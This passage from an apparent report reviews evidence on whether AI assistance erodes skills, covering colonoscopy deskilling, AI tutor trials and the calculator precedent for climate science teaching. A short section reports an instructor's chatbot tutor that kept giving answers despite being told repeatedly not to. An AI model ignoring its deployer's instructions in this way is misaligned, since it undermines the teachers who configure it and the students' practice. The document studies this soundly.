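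The study has no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so the fall may be due to something else that changed at the four centres, such as the workload or the patients' health. The fall was largest in the centres with the highest detection rates at the start. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but chance would produce the same pattern. A centre that happened to have an unusually good three months before AI was introduced would tend to do worse in the next three anyway.

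Many trials have found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas (Hospital + Healthcare, *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, 2025). Yet the Polish doctors did not find significantly more with AI than they had before it was introduced, according to a news summary reposted by Awesome Capital (2025). Their own skill may have declined enough to cancel the benefit, or something unrelated may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

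However, Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts. If so, an experienced climate scientist might learn from an AI agent's work even if a first-year student would learn very little from it.

### How the studies compare

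None of these studies tested a group of climate students. The closest participants were about 65 Middlebury undergraduates who studied carbon capture but did not analyse any climate data. Only Strömberg and colleagues followed individual learners for as long as two years, and they could not assign AI use at random. The table gives the main results. For Liu and colleagues, it shows the second experiment because that one fixed the main flaw in the first.

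| Study | People and task | While using AI | Later, without AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Turkish high-school students, mathematics | 48% more practice problems correct | Exam scores 17% lower | Exam straight after practice |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Same school and topics | 127% more practice problems correct | No clear difference | Exam straight after practice |
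| Liu and colleagues | 667 US adults, fractions | More problems correct | 71% correct, compared with 77% | Immediate test, no reward for effort |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, new code library | Not reliably faster | Quiz 4.15 points lower out of 27 | Small, and only about an hour long |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, reading and essay | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | Tests 0.28 standard deviations higher the same day, 0.21 after a week | Same study time for both groups |
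| Strömberg and colleagues | 26,811 Chinese school students, all main subjects | Homework scores 18% higher, in 30% less time | Monthly exam scores 20% lower | Not randomised, self-reported starting dates |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 people, essays | Weaker brain connectivity, poorer recall | Less engaged | Only 18 people in the last session |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Doctors at four Polish centres, colonoscopy | No significant gain over the period before AI | Adenomas found in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% | No comparison centres without AI |

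## AI tutors and course designs meant to preserve practice

In the Turkish trial, ordinary AI help lowered exam scores, but an assistant that gave hints instead of answers did no clear harm. The damage may therefore depend on how teachers set up the AI and when students use it, which a university can partly control. Later trials of AI tutors have had mixed results, though, from doubled learning in a Harvard physics course to lower grades at the University of Maryland.

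### How an AI tutor is built

Most AI tutors are ordinary language models with hidden instructions that a program adds to everything the student types. The instructions might tell the model to ask for an attempt first, give one hint at a time and never state the final answer. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers built each tutor from just two sets of instructions, one for planning lessons and writing practice problems and one for the live conversation. Students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, learned as much from these tutors as from human ones.

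If an AI tutor gets the physics wrong, its hints will sound confident but mislead students, so developers often also supply course material, such as a teacher's worked solution and a list of common mistakes. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin gave his AI physics tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, according to The Hechinger Report. Maryland's assistant used retrieval, in which a program searches files chosen by the instructor for passages related to the student's question and adds them to the model's input.

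Teachers can also write the hints in stages. For example, a student might report 87°C in the exercise on the Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect. The tutor might first ask whether that is plausible. If she is still stuck, it asks which part of the planet sunlight falls on and which part radiates heat. It then tells her to compare the area of a disc with that of a sphere, and gives her the factor of 4 only in the last hint. If the tutor started with the disc, she would miss the most useful step, which is noticing that something is wrong.

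Checking the student's reasoning matters because a correct answer can come from a guess or a shortcut. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) paraphrases an exchange from a Tennessee school in which a student correctly gives an angle as 60 degrees and the tutor asks how. The student explains that the angle is less than 90 degrees and all the other options are more. That reasoning is sound, but it would have failed if the question had offered a second acute angle. A program that only marked the answer would have missed that weakness.

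UC San Diego's *This Bespoke AI Tutor Helps Students Learn* describes a tutor for a computer science course that its developers trained never to simply give students the answer. But a chatbot may not follow the instructions it is given. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) interviewed an instructor who had rewritten the instructions several times, but the chatbot kept answering the discussion questions.

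### How students get round it

The easiest way to get around a tutor that withholds answers is to open a chatbot that gives them. Palmer (2026) notes in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the Maryland students could use other AI tools throughout the trial. No course can prevent this on a student's own laptop.

Students can also keep using an AI tutor while doing very little. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages that students in Tennessee sent to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. About 39% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts, and 13% were replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer. One student asked for the answer because they saw no point in redoing a problem the program had already marked wrong. Another 9% of messages were off-topic, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The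 bare answers are hard to interpret, because a tutor that keeps asking questions will get many short replies.

But the median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

### A physics tutor at Harvard

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to climate science. The 194 students were taking Physical Sciences 2, a physics course for life-science majors, in autumn 2023. According to Harvard (2024), the team wrote separate instructions for each lesson so that the tutor would behave like an experienced instructor.

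Each student had one lesson in class and another with the AI tutor, in random order. Because every student tried both methods, differences in ability between groups matter much less. On tests right after each lesson, students had gained roughly twice as much from the tutor as from the class.

The class was a demanding comparison because Kestin doesn't give traditional lectures; his students work on problems together before he explains them. The tutor used the same activities and encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. Since both groups tried problems first and got help later, the trial didn't compare AI help with working unaided. The tutor may have done better because students could work at their own pace or ask questions as soon as they were stuck, but the trial didn't test these explanations separately.

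Two lessons can't show whether students would solve problems better by the end of a course. The instructors who built the tutor also knew the material and its difficulties extremely well, and other departments may not be able to copy it. The Hechinger Report says Kestin doesn't take his result to mean that AI should replace teachers, despite the paper's provocative title.

The evidence from school physics is weaker. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials of the tutoring platform Medly in GCSE science, which British pupils usually take at about 16. Pupils assigned to Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test did not take the second (38% in physics), and the comparison group lost more pupils than the Medly group. If the missing pupils differed from those who stayed, the true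 effect could be larger or smaller.

### Mathematics in Sierra Leone and Tennessee

Google DeepMind's trial in Sierra Leone tested both a teaching method and an AI tutor. The trial, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), included 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that poses questions, in half of their lessons for eight weeks.

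In these lessons, the teachers introduced the aims, had students work with Gemini in pairs on a shared device, led a discussion and then summarised the main points. They also wrote the opening prompts. Teachers in both groups received the same five to six hours of training, so the training alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on the final test, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. They used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 Google had asked for, and only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers. Google was testing its own product, although an outside company wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel,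 the group with results from both rounds.

Stronger students gained more. Google's estimates imply roughly

gain = 0.258 + 0.195 × starting level

where the starting level is in standard deviations above or below the average. A student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one the same distance below would gain only about 0.06. A tutor that asks questions may be of little use to someone who can't yet answer them, but Google suspects that motivation and reading skills also matter.

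Oreopoulos and Low's trial in Tennessee lasted two school years and covered 18 middle schools. In each school they randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo in daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and practice software without an AI tutor. The program raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and 0.08 in the second year.

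In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, instead emphasizes the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a student who took part for a full year. Many students left the remedial sessions as they improved, so this is a fair estimate of what the whole program can do. But none of these figures measures the effect of the AI tutor alone, because the students also received Khan Academy exercises matched to their test results.

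Oreopoulos and Low think most of the gain came from the exercises. Scores rose by about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice, while earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor had found about 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms. Among students with access to Khanmigo, those who chatted with it more did no better once the researchers accounted for how many skills they had mastered. The gain was still good for about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring produces larger gains, typically 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, but costs several thousand dollars.

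For most of the trial, students had to click to open Khanmigo. In January 2026 Khan Academy made it open automatically, but students sent it no more messages than before, so the extra click wasn't the main obstacle. The issue, Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, is that most students don't use it as a tutor. Other programs have had the same trouble. LA School Report describes one whose students were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

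Use can be higher when teachers assign the work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona district where teachers set problems on Goblins, a site with an AI tutor that can speak. Half of the 6,000 students did at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who did fewer or none. The study was not randomised, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were keener on mathematics.

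### Opposite results at universities

The University of Maryland trial at first looks the most worrying of the four. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who ran the fractions experiments. They randomly chose half the instructors to add an assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it, and their participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

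The grade result is less certain across the whole trial. The October 2026 abstract of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* gives the effect on grades only for sections of the same course. A conference version reports a grade loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10.

Very few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the paper's own figures: about 15% of the students with access tried it at least once, and about 40% of those had only one session. If access affected only the students who used it, then

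average effect of access = share who used it × average effect on each user

and a loss of 0.29 from 15% of students would mean about 1.9 standard deviations per user. That would take someone from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%, in many cases after a single session. This is hard to believe.

The assistant may have affected other students indirectly, for instance if instructors relied on it and gave less help themselves. The result could also be due to chance, because each group had only 15 instructors, all with their own habits. Final grades also depend on how strictly an instructor marks, so stricter marking in a few courses would look like worse learning. Bartanen, an education professor, considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported at best.

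The trial also did little to test a tutor that protects students' practice. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode switched on. Most students had an unrestricted assistant that could search the course files. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on their own work. Jennifer King Rice, Maryland's provost, who co-wrote the paper, told Palmer that the study had no clear findings, and the university has held off on a wider release.

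In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported the opposite result from a trial with 7,200 students at 19 universities. The team included Hamsa Bastani, who led the Turkish trial. They randomly assigned classes in applied subjects such as statistics and forecasting to start using AI immediately or a term later. Instructors designed their own tools, including tutors for exam practice and coaches that questioned students, and most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

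Li and colleagues compared exam scores with those from the same courses in earlier terms, then compared the changes between the two groups. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the AI classes (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), or 0.26 more if every class counts equally (0.02 to 0.51). The exams were mostly on paper and supervised, so they measured unaided performance. The intervals are wide, but this is still better evidence on learning than Maryland's final grades.

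### What separates the good results from the bad

The five trials differed in nearly every respect.

| Trial | Students | What teachers did | Actual use | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 Harvard undergraduates | Wrote instructions for each lesson | One whole lesson each | Test straight after the lesson | About twice the learning gain |
| Google | 1,763 school students in Sierra Leone | Planned and led the lessons | About 15 hours over the trial | Mathematics test from an outside company | 0.26 standard deviations higher |
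| Oreopoulos and Low | Tennessee students below grade level | Supervised practice sessions | Typically on a third of practice days | District's regular mathematics test | 0.06 to 0.08 higher per year |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | Chose course files, but rarely used tutoring mode | 15% tried it at least once | Final course grades | 0.37 lower in sections of the same course |
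| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | Designed their own AI tools | Uneven | Mostly supervised paper exams | 0.26 to 0.32 higher |

The best results came from trials in which teachers had planned the tutoring carefully. Teacher involvement may explain this, but no trial in the table randomly varied how much the teachers did. Li and colleagues credit their success to letting instructors design the tools, but none of their classes used a standard tool for comparison, and they had too few classes to tell which designs worked best.

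The effect of actual use is just as hard to isolate. Google estimates that students in Sierra Leone who completed the full 12 hours gained 0.38 standard deviations, but the researchers didn't assign hours at random. Their calculation assumes that being in a Gemini classroom helped students only through the time they spent using Gemini, but better-planned lessons might also have helped them.

Researchers have partly tested whether the effect of AI depends on students' level by comparing stronger and weaker students within randomised trials. Stronger students benefited more in Sierra Leone, while in Tennessee, where all the students were already behind, the differences were too small to detect. Neither result shows how AI would affect first-year students in a climate department.

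In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how a tutor's response to mistakes affects learning. They gave more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district practice software with or without AI help, and also randomly chose which students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. The students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, combining AI with the three-in-a-row rule produced the most encouraging results, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material from the first exercise. Together with the Turkish trial, this is modest evidence that the rules around an AI tutor affect what students learn from it.

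### Working without AI first

A course can also change the point at which students use AI. At a forum in Seoul in November 2026, Christian Wallraven, a professor of AI at Korea University, described three kinds of students. "Centaurs" switch between doing work themselves and directing an AI, "cyborgs" use AI in nearly every step, and "Claude-monkeys" hand over the whole task. *Korea's speed, Finland's lifelong learning could build human skills in AI age* (Kim, 2026) reports that Wallraven thinks centaurs tend to learn their subject but may become less skilled with AI, while cyborgs tend to become skilled with AI but may learn less of their subject.

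He proposes that students learn the basics without AI, then work as centaurs, and later as cyborgs. In a climate course, first-years might derive an energy balance by hand and write a short script to plot one weather station's record. The next year, they could define heavy rain, choose the data, and check the output themselves, while an agent writes the code. By the final year, they could use an agent throughout a project and defend the results.

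No trial has followed students through such a sequence. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tried a very short version with 334 university students, who were rewarded for good scores on a test. One group had only a textbook, another got an AI tutor after reading alone for ten minutes, and a third had the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but students who had it from the start did better than those who got it later.

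This is evidence against a blanket rule that students should always work alone first. It doesn't refute Wallraven's proposal, whose first stage would last months and aim at skills that students can use without help. Spending ten minutes with a textbook is also different from attempting a problem. Beginners will still need worked examples, so a first year without AI should include explanations.

The staff cost of taking AI away from first-year students depends on who helps them instead. A student who can't ask an AI late at night needs a worked solution, a classmate, or a teaching assistant the next day. In the trial by Li and colleagues, 84% of the instructors cited on-demand help, including when no teaching assistant was available, as a reason for using AI. Departments that remove this help will probably have to pay for more teaching hours.

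### Exams, tutorials and faulty code

Supervised exams make it harder for students to finish a course without noticing that they can't do the work, and they give students who care mainly about marks a reason to practise. But the evidence that exams would repair the harm from AI is indirect. Students in the Turkish and Chinese studies took closed-book exams and still did worse after using AI for practice. An end-of-term exam may come too late to change how students do their homework, so several short exams would probably work better.

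Grades may not reveal whether AI is weakening students' problem-solving. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) estimates how grades changed after AI became available in courses with more unsupervised assessment. The estimated change was only 0.01 grade points higher in courses where all of the grade was unsupervised than in courses where none was (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.10). The paper contrasts this with an estimate of 0.12 by Chirikov, who compared courses by how much of their work involved writing or coding. A steady average doesn't prove that students did the work themselves, because instructors may have set harder tasks or marked more strictly.

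Written exams take fairly little staff time because one person can supervise many students. A student can do the Earth's energy balance on paper in twenty minutes, but finding the right files for a real flood takes a computer and more time. Students could do that in a computer lab without internet access. For a class of 150, the size of the career course Boos was teaching in 2025, a lab with 30 seats would need five sittings, or ten hours of supervision if each sitting lasted two hours.

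Oral exams test whether a student can respond to an unexpected question. An examiner could ask why incoming sunlight is divided by 4 in the energy balance, then ask what would change if the planet didn't rotate. At 15 minutes each, 150 students would take one examiner 37.5 hours, or about a full working week. A second examiner would make the marking more consistent but double the examiner time. Students who understand the physics may also do badly because they are nervous.

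*What's Old Is New* (2026) describes an experiment in a ten-week probability course in spring 2026. Some students attended weekly small-group tutorials, and their performance there replaced homework in their grade. They still handed in written homework, but nobody graded it. The other students handed in graded homework, attended ordinary weekly sections and were told that AI would probably hurt their exam results. Both groups had the same lectures and in-class exams. The paper reports that the tutorials improved learning.

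The result is promising because the course changed what earned marks without monitoring students' laptops. But the tutorials changed the teaching as well as the assessment, so students may have learned more from the discussion than from knowing they would have to explain themselves. Tutorials also take more staff time. A class of 150 meeting weekly in groups of five for 50 minutes would need 25 staff hours a week, compared with about four for ordinary sections of 30.

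Students can also practise by explaining or repairing code when an agent can write the first version. Suppose a teacher hands out a script that averages a city's temperature for each year and draws a graph ending in a sudden jump of 2°C. The data stop in September of the final year, so the last average leaves out the cold final three months. If the city's temperature varies smoothly between 5°C at New Year and 25°C in early July, the full year averages 15°C, but the first nine months average about 17°C. A student who knows the climate might suspect the jump before reading the code.

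There is little direct evidence on exercises in which students repair broken scripts. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that debugging needs its own practice, but worked examples did better in the experiments on electrical circuits. A sensible course might therefore show students several repaired scripts before giving them a broken one to fix.

An AI agent may find the missing months in seconds, so the exercise works only if students do it under supervision or explain their repair in person. Five minutes of questions for each of 150 students would take 12.5 hours. Teachers also need time to invent faults that produce believable results, although they can reuse the script with data from another city.

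### Rethinking the curriculum

Choi Jae-boong, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, thinks universities have put too much effort into keeping AI out of assignments. In a keynote in Seoul in September 2026, he likened this to an "isolationist policy" against technology from outside. *Universities must rethink curricula instead of restricting students' use of AI* (Nam, 2026) reports his view that restriction "only makes the side effects more pronounced." He wants courses that show students how AI will transform their field and what kind of people employers will look for.

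Choi expects AI agents to even out differences in practical ability. He argues that the era of asking AI the right questions is already over, so education should develop creativity, critical thinking, communication and collaboration. He thinks that being someone others want to work with will matter more as agents take over more of the practical work.

He is right that a ban on AI in homework is almost impossible to enforce, and a climate course that ignored AI agents would leave out much of how researchers now work. He is less clear about how students would learn to think critically under his alternative. A student can't criticise a monsoon projection without knowing something about rainfall and the data, so someone has to decide which parts of that knowledge students should still learn by doing the work themselves.

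Sasha Rakhlin, who directs MIT's Statistics and Data Science Center, addressed that problem the following month, though he wasn't replying to Choi. "Intellectual muscles develop through exercise," he told Koperniak (2026) in an interview published as *3 Questions*. He was speaking mainly about graduate students, who have long gained intuition from routine calculations, coding and failed approaches. Delegating those tasks to AI can remove that experience, though it also lets students attempt more ambitious projects.

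Rakhlin agrees with Choi that universities have to change, and he doesn't assume that AI will remain unable to match human judgement. He advises distinguishing "unnecessary friction from work through which expertise develops." In the monsoon project, converting file formats is mostly friction, while working out why a graph looks wrong is probably worth protecting. Unit conversion is harder to classify. Looking up a conversion factor teaches very little, but a student who has produced rainfall 86,400 times too small may be quicker to spot the next impossible number.

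A teacher could protect practice without banning AI from the whole course. In a weekly three-hour lab, students could spend the first hour working on estimates and faulty graphs without AI, then use agents for the rest. The teacher would have to cut something else to make room for that hour, and Choi's new courses on AI would compete for space in the same timetable.

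## Whether climate scientists still need to solve problems unaided

Setting aside an hour a week for students to work without AI makes sense only if climate scientists will still need what students learn in that hour. People usually argue that they will, because somebody has to check the AI agents' work.

### An average that looks right

A student might ask an agent how much the planet warms in a climate simulation, and the agent might start from the warming in three bands of latitude.

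| Latitude band, both hemispheres | Warming | Share of the Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 1°C | 0.500 |
| 30° to 60° | 1.5°C | 0.366 |
| 60° to 90° | 3°C | 0.134 |

The simplest code adds the three warmings and divides by three:

plain average = (1 + 1.5 + 3) ÷ 3 = 1.83°C

But the bands cover very different areas. Counting both hemispheres, the share of a sphere's surface between latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ is sin φ₂ − sin φ₁, which gives the figures in the last column. The correct average is

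area-weighted average = (0.5 × 1) + (0.366 × 1.5) + (0.134 × 3) = 1.45°C

The faulty code runs without an error message, and its result of 1.83°C of warming is believable but 26% too high. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so the extra 0.38°C is equivalent to roughly 20 years of emissions at the current rate.

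An obvious test, running the code on an invented planet that warms by 2°C everywhere, wouldn't reveal the fault, because the faulty and correct versions both return 2°C. A planet where only the polar band warms, by 1°C, would reveal it, because the faulty code gives 0.33°C and the correct code 0.13°C. But anyone who thinks of that test probably suspects the weights already.

The error also differs between simulations. If a second simulation warms by 1.45°C at all latitudes, its true average matches the first one's, but the faulty code makes the first look 0.38°C warmer. A student could then write a thoughtful explanation of a difference that doesn't exist.

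Global temperature is easy to check, since the student could run the same code on past observations and compare the result with published figures. A new measure, such as the number of dangerously humid days on farmland, may have no published answer. A student working in 2026 would also have to wait 54 years to compare a projection for 2080 with what happens. She can test the model on past decades in the meantime, but learned models that do well on past weather can still fail in a warmer climate.

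### Whether AI could do the checking

Agents may well catch such errors better than people do. The averaging mistake is well known, and CMIP-Forge's developers have written a program that warns about it. They had to understand the problem once, and now a user who has never heard of area weights can get the warning. On this view, the field needs some people who know why the weights are there, but not every graduate has to know.

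A person can be a worse checker than an agent and still be useful, though, if the two make different mistakes. Suppose they review 1,000 analyses, of which 100 are wrong. The agent catches 95 of the errors, while the person would catch only 60 working alone. Together they leave

errors left = 100 × (1 − 0.95) × (1 − person's success rate on the errors the agent missed)

If the person catches those errors as reliably as any others, two remain instead of five. If she learned the subject mostly from the same agent, she may miss the same five, in which case her review achieves nothing. This is a reason to have some scientists who learned to solve problems independently, even if agents become better at solving them.

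If she also wrongly objects to 2% of the 900 correct analyses, her colleagues have to deal with 18 false alarms to catch three real errors. That is worth the effort if one of the errors concerns a dam, but not if they all concern the colours on a map. These numbers are invented, but the share of false alarms rises as agents improve. If an agent missed only one error in 1,000 analyses, almost all of a human checker's objections would be false alarms.

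Recent mathematics shows how fast the agents might improve. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a viscous fluid, and numerical models of the atmosphere use simplified versions of them. For decades nobody knew whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that it can even without an outside force. They and Matei Coiculescu also proved this for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. These November proofs relied heavily on AI, and the mathematician Terence Tao described them in a post that month.

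The results matter for Boos's warning because agents solved a problem in fluid dynamics that had defeated very good human problem-solvers. They don't mean that weather forecasts are wrong. Plus' *Has AI cracked 1m maths problem* similarly reassures readers about aircraft. Before the 2026 proofs, Pedram Hassanzadeh, whose group ran the cyclone experiments described earlier, told Physics World, in *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*, that a singularity in the Euler equations is a sign of "physics that is missing" at very small scales. Numerical models don't represent those scales anyway.

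They can also do work much closer to a student's. theinfinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia* gave two agents nine projects of the kind a beginning doctoral student might try in statistical genetics, and concluded that language models can now mimic PhD-level abilities. The prompts came from someone who had kept a list of good projects and knew which quantity each one should estimate. But agents may eventually be able to write such a list themselves. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, asks in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems and stay poor at everything else.

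In a partial answer to Koperniak, Rakhlin, like Hoyer, links AI's progress in a subject to how quickly and reliably someone can check the results. By that reasoning, AI should improve more slowly at judging projections for 2080 than at mathematics. But slow checking would limit AI in only part of climate science, because much of the daily work is code, which can be tested quickly, and weather forecasts can be checked within days.

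### What happened with calculators

In the other response published by Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues from the history of longitude. Finding it was once a great scientific problem that attracted enormous effort and large rewards. GPS now does it for people with no expertise, and nobody mourns the lost skill. Nguyen expects today's objections to AI in mathematics will likewise look wrong in hindsight.

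He is right about longitude, but a ship's captain with a faulty GPS receiver will usually notice the error when the coast isn't where the receiver indicates. Calculators are a better comparison because researchers measured what happened to students who used them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words", but the linguist Rodriguez Louro (2025) argues in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’* that the phrase is misleading.

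*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 reports on calculators in American schools. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at arithmetic and problem-solving with pencil and paper. In Grade 4 (about age nine or ten), however, sustained use seemed to damage basic skills.

Ellington (2000) added 53 newer studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*. On tests that allowed calculators, students improved at both calculation and problem-solving. Problem-solving also improved on tests without calculators, which are the better comparison with Boos's warning. Calculation skills on those tests improved for weaker students and for average students in high school, and otherwise stayed about the same. The gains were modest, and Drijvers describes the effects in a later review by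 Ellington as small.

In Britain, Hodgen's *Evidence for Review of Mathematics Teaching* (2018) drew on 66 meta-analyses of mathematics teaching in general. Its section on calculators, quoted in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, concludes that calculators don't generally hinder arithmetic but advises against using them daily in primary school.

People worried that calculators would ruin a basic skill, and for most students they didn't. This is evidence against assuming the worst about AI. But Hembree's result was for calculators used alongside traditional instruction, when students were still learning and practising arithmetic, so it doesn't show what happens when a tool replaces the practice. A climate department would most want to know whether students keep their skills over time and apply them to new kinds of problem. Ellington found too little data to answer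 the first question and could not analyse the second.

People using a calculator, like those using a numerical model, still have to decide what to calculate. In the warming example, a student with a calculator makes the mistake of dividing by three herself, so she has a fair chance of remembering that choice when a teacher questions it. If an agent does the calculation, she may never find out that a choice was made.

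The software developer Hans (2026) adds in *Understanding how software works* that older tools have specifications. If a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, behaves wrongly, an engineer can trace the fault and fix it permanently. A language model has no specification for turning a plain-English request into code, and the same request can produce different code tomorrow. This is a fair objection to trusting the agent, but a scientist can test the code it writes like any other code.

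Schools also changed what they taught. The Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* reported that calculators had helped revive the teaching of estimation as a way to check whether an answer was roughly right. Estimation would also catch the faulty average. Half the planet warms by 1°C and most of the rest by 1.5°C, so the answer must be a little above 1.25°C, and 1.83°C is suspicious even without checking the code. A student can make that estimate in her head only if she knows that the tropics cover half the globe.

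### Understanding as the purpose of the work

Another reply is that science has always been about more than getting answers. Tao posted the best-known statement of this view, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed that September. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and say they often set problems mainly to develop students' skills. Years of training used to produce both an answer and a person who could ask the next question, but AI can now produce the answer without anyone being trained.

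Some critics accept the ideal but doubt that mathematicians have lived up to it. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), Lior Pachter, who writes about computational biology, agrees that AI companies don't put understanding first, but argues that mathematicians haven't nurtured their students and ideas with much care either. Doğan points out that universities have always rewarded papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently.

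Pressure to publish could undermine climate students' training even if everyone agrees on its value. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that learners who take time to master their material risk falling behind others who use AI to produce more. A doctoral student who spends a month learning how a cloud scheme works may have one fewer paper when she applies for jobs. The field may therefore need a skill that individual students have no good reason to learn.

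The case for understanding for its own sake is weaker in climate science than in pure mathematics. An Indian farmer deciding when to plant benefits from a correct monsoon forecast even if nobody can explain how the model made it. For that farmer, understanding is, as Nguyen says, "in some sense, a luxury". But understanding is also useful in climate science, because it gives people a reason to believe or doubt a projection before events can test it. Someone who knows that the Himalayas hold back cold, dry air can ask whether a model's mountains are high enough to do so.

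Mol argues that for the foreseeable future people will want to understand the answers to important questions and to decide which questions are important, even if computers produce all the answers. Someone has to trust the results, explain them to others and apply them. Otherwise, he fears, a small educated elite with smart computers will run society and hardly anyone will be able to verify what they say. He therefore wants universities to focus on teaching people to understand and leave the race for results to the AI companies.

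Boos argues that scientists lose the ability to reason when they get immediate answers, because they spend hardly any time thinking and have probably asked the wrong question without noticing. He suggests that they first ask themselves whether it is important to understand the answer and, if it is, tell the AI to respond only with questions that make them reason it out.

Mol's own example is a formula for how particles such as cloud droplets collide and merge. The rate at which droplets of size *k* form is

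½ × sum of K(i,j) × n(i) × n(j), over all sizes i and j that add up to k

where n is the number of droplets of each size and K describes how readily two sizes merge. The question is why the ½ is there. A droplet of size 3 can form from sizes 1 and 2, and the sum includes that pair twice, once as (1,2) and once as (2,1). The ½ corrects the double counting. An AI could explain this in one sentence, but Mol's AI asks him for a guess.

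This advice is sensible for a working scientist but harder for a first-year student to follow, because she has to know which answers are worth understanding before she understands them. She might, for example, treat the ½ as a minor detail and move on.

### Choosing the questions and answering for the results

According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), Michael Brenner, who works at Harvard and also collaborates with Google, found in 2025 that AI models that had struggled with the easiest problems in his graduate course could now solve the hardest ones. He therefore redesigned the course instead of banning AI from it.

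In Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026), a researcher warns that scientists who use AI as a "proxy" graduate student may damage the training of the next generation. In *‘I don’t know if this is going to turn out well’* (Boles, 2026), Brenner says universities need more graduate students because each one should now achieve more. Whether they do depends on how many worthwhile questions there are and who will pay for the research. A laboratory with a fixed list of projects might hire fewer students if each one became more productive.

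Brenner also thinks that universities must remain arbiters of truth. When the first Navier–Stokes result came out, he stopped his other work and spent five days checking it, and in October he was still not quite convinced. "I don't think machines can be the arbiters of truth," he said. The proof is a poor example for his argument because a computer had already checked it. A climate projection would be a better one, because no program can certify that a model predicts the clouds of 2080 correctly, so specialists have to weigh incomplete evidence and disagree about it in public.

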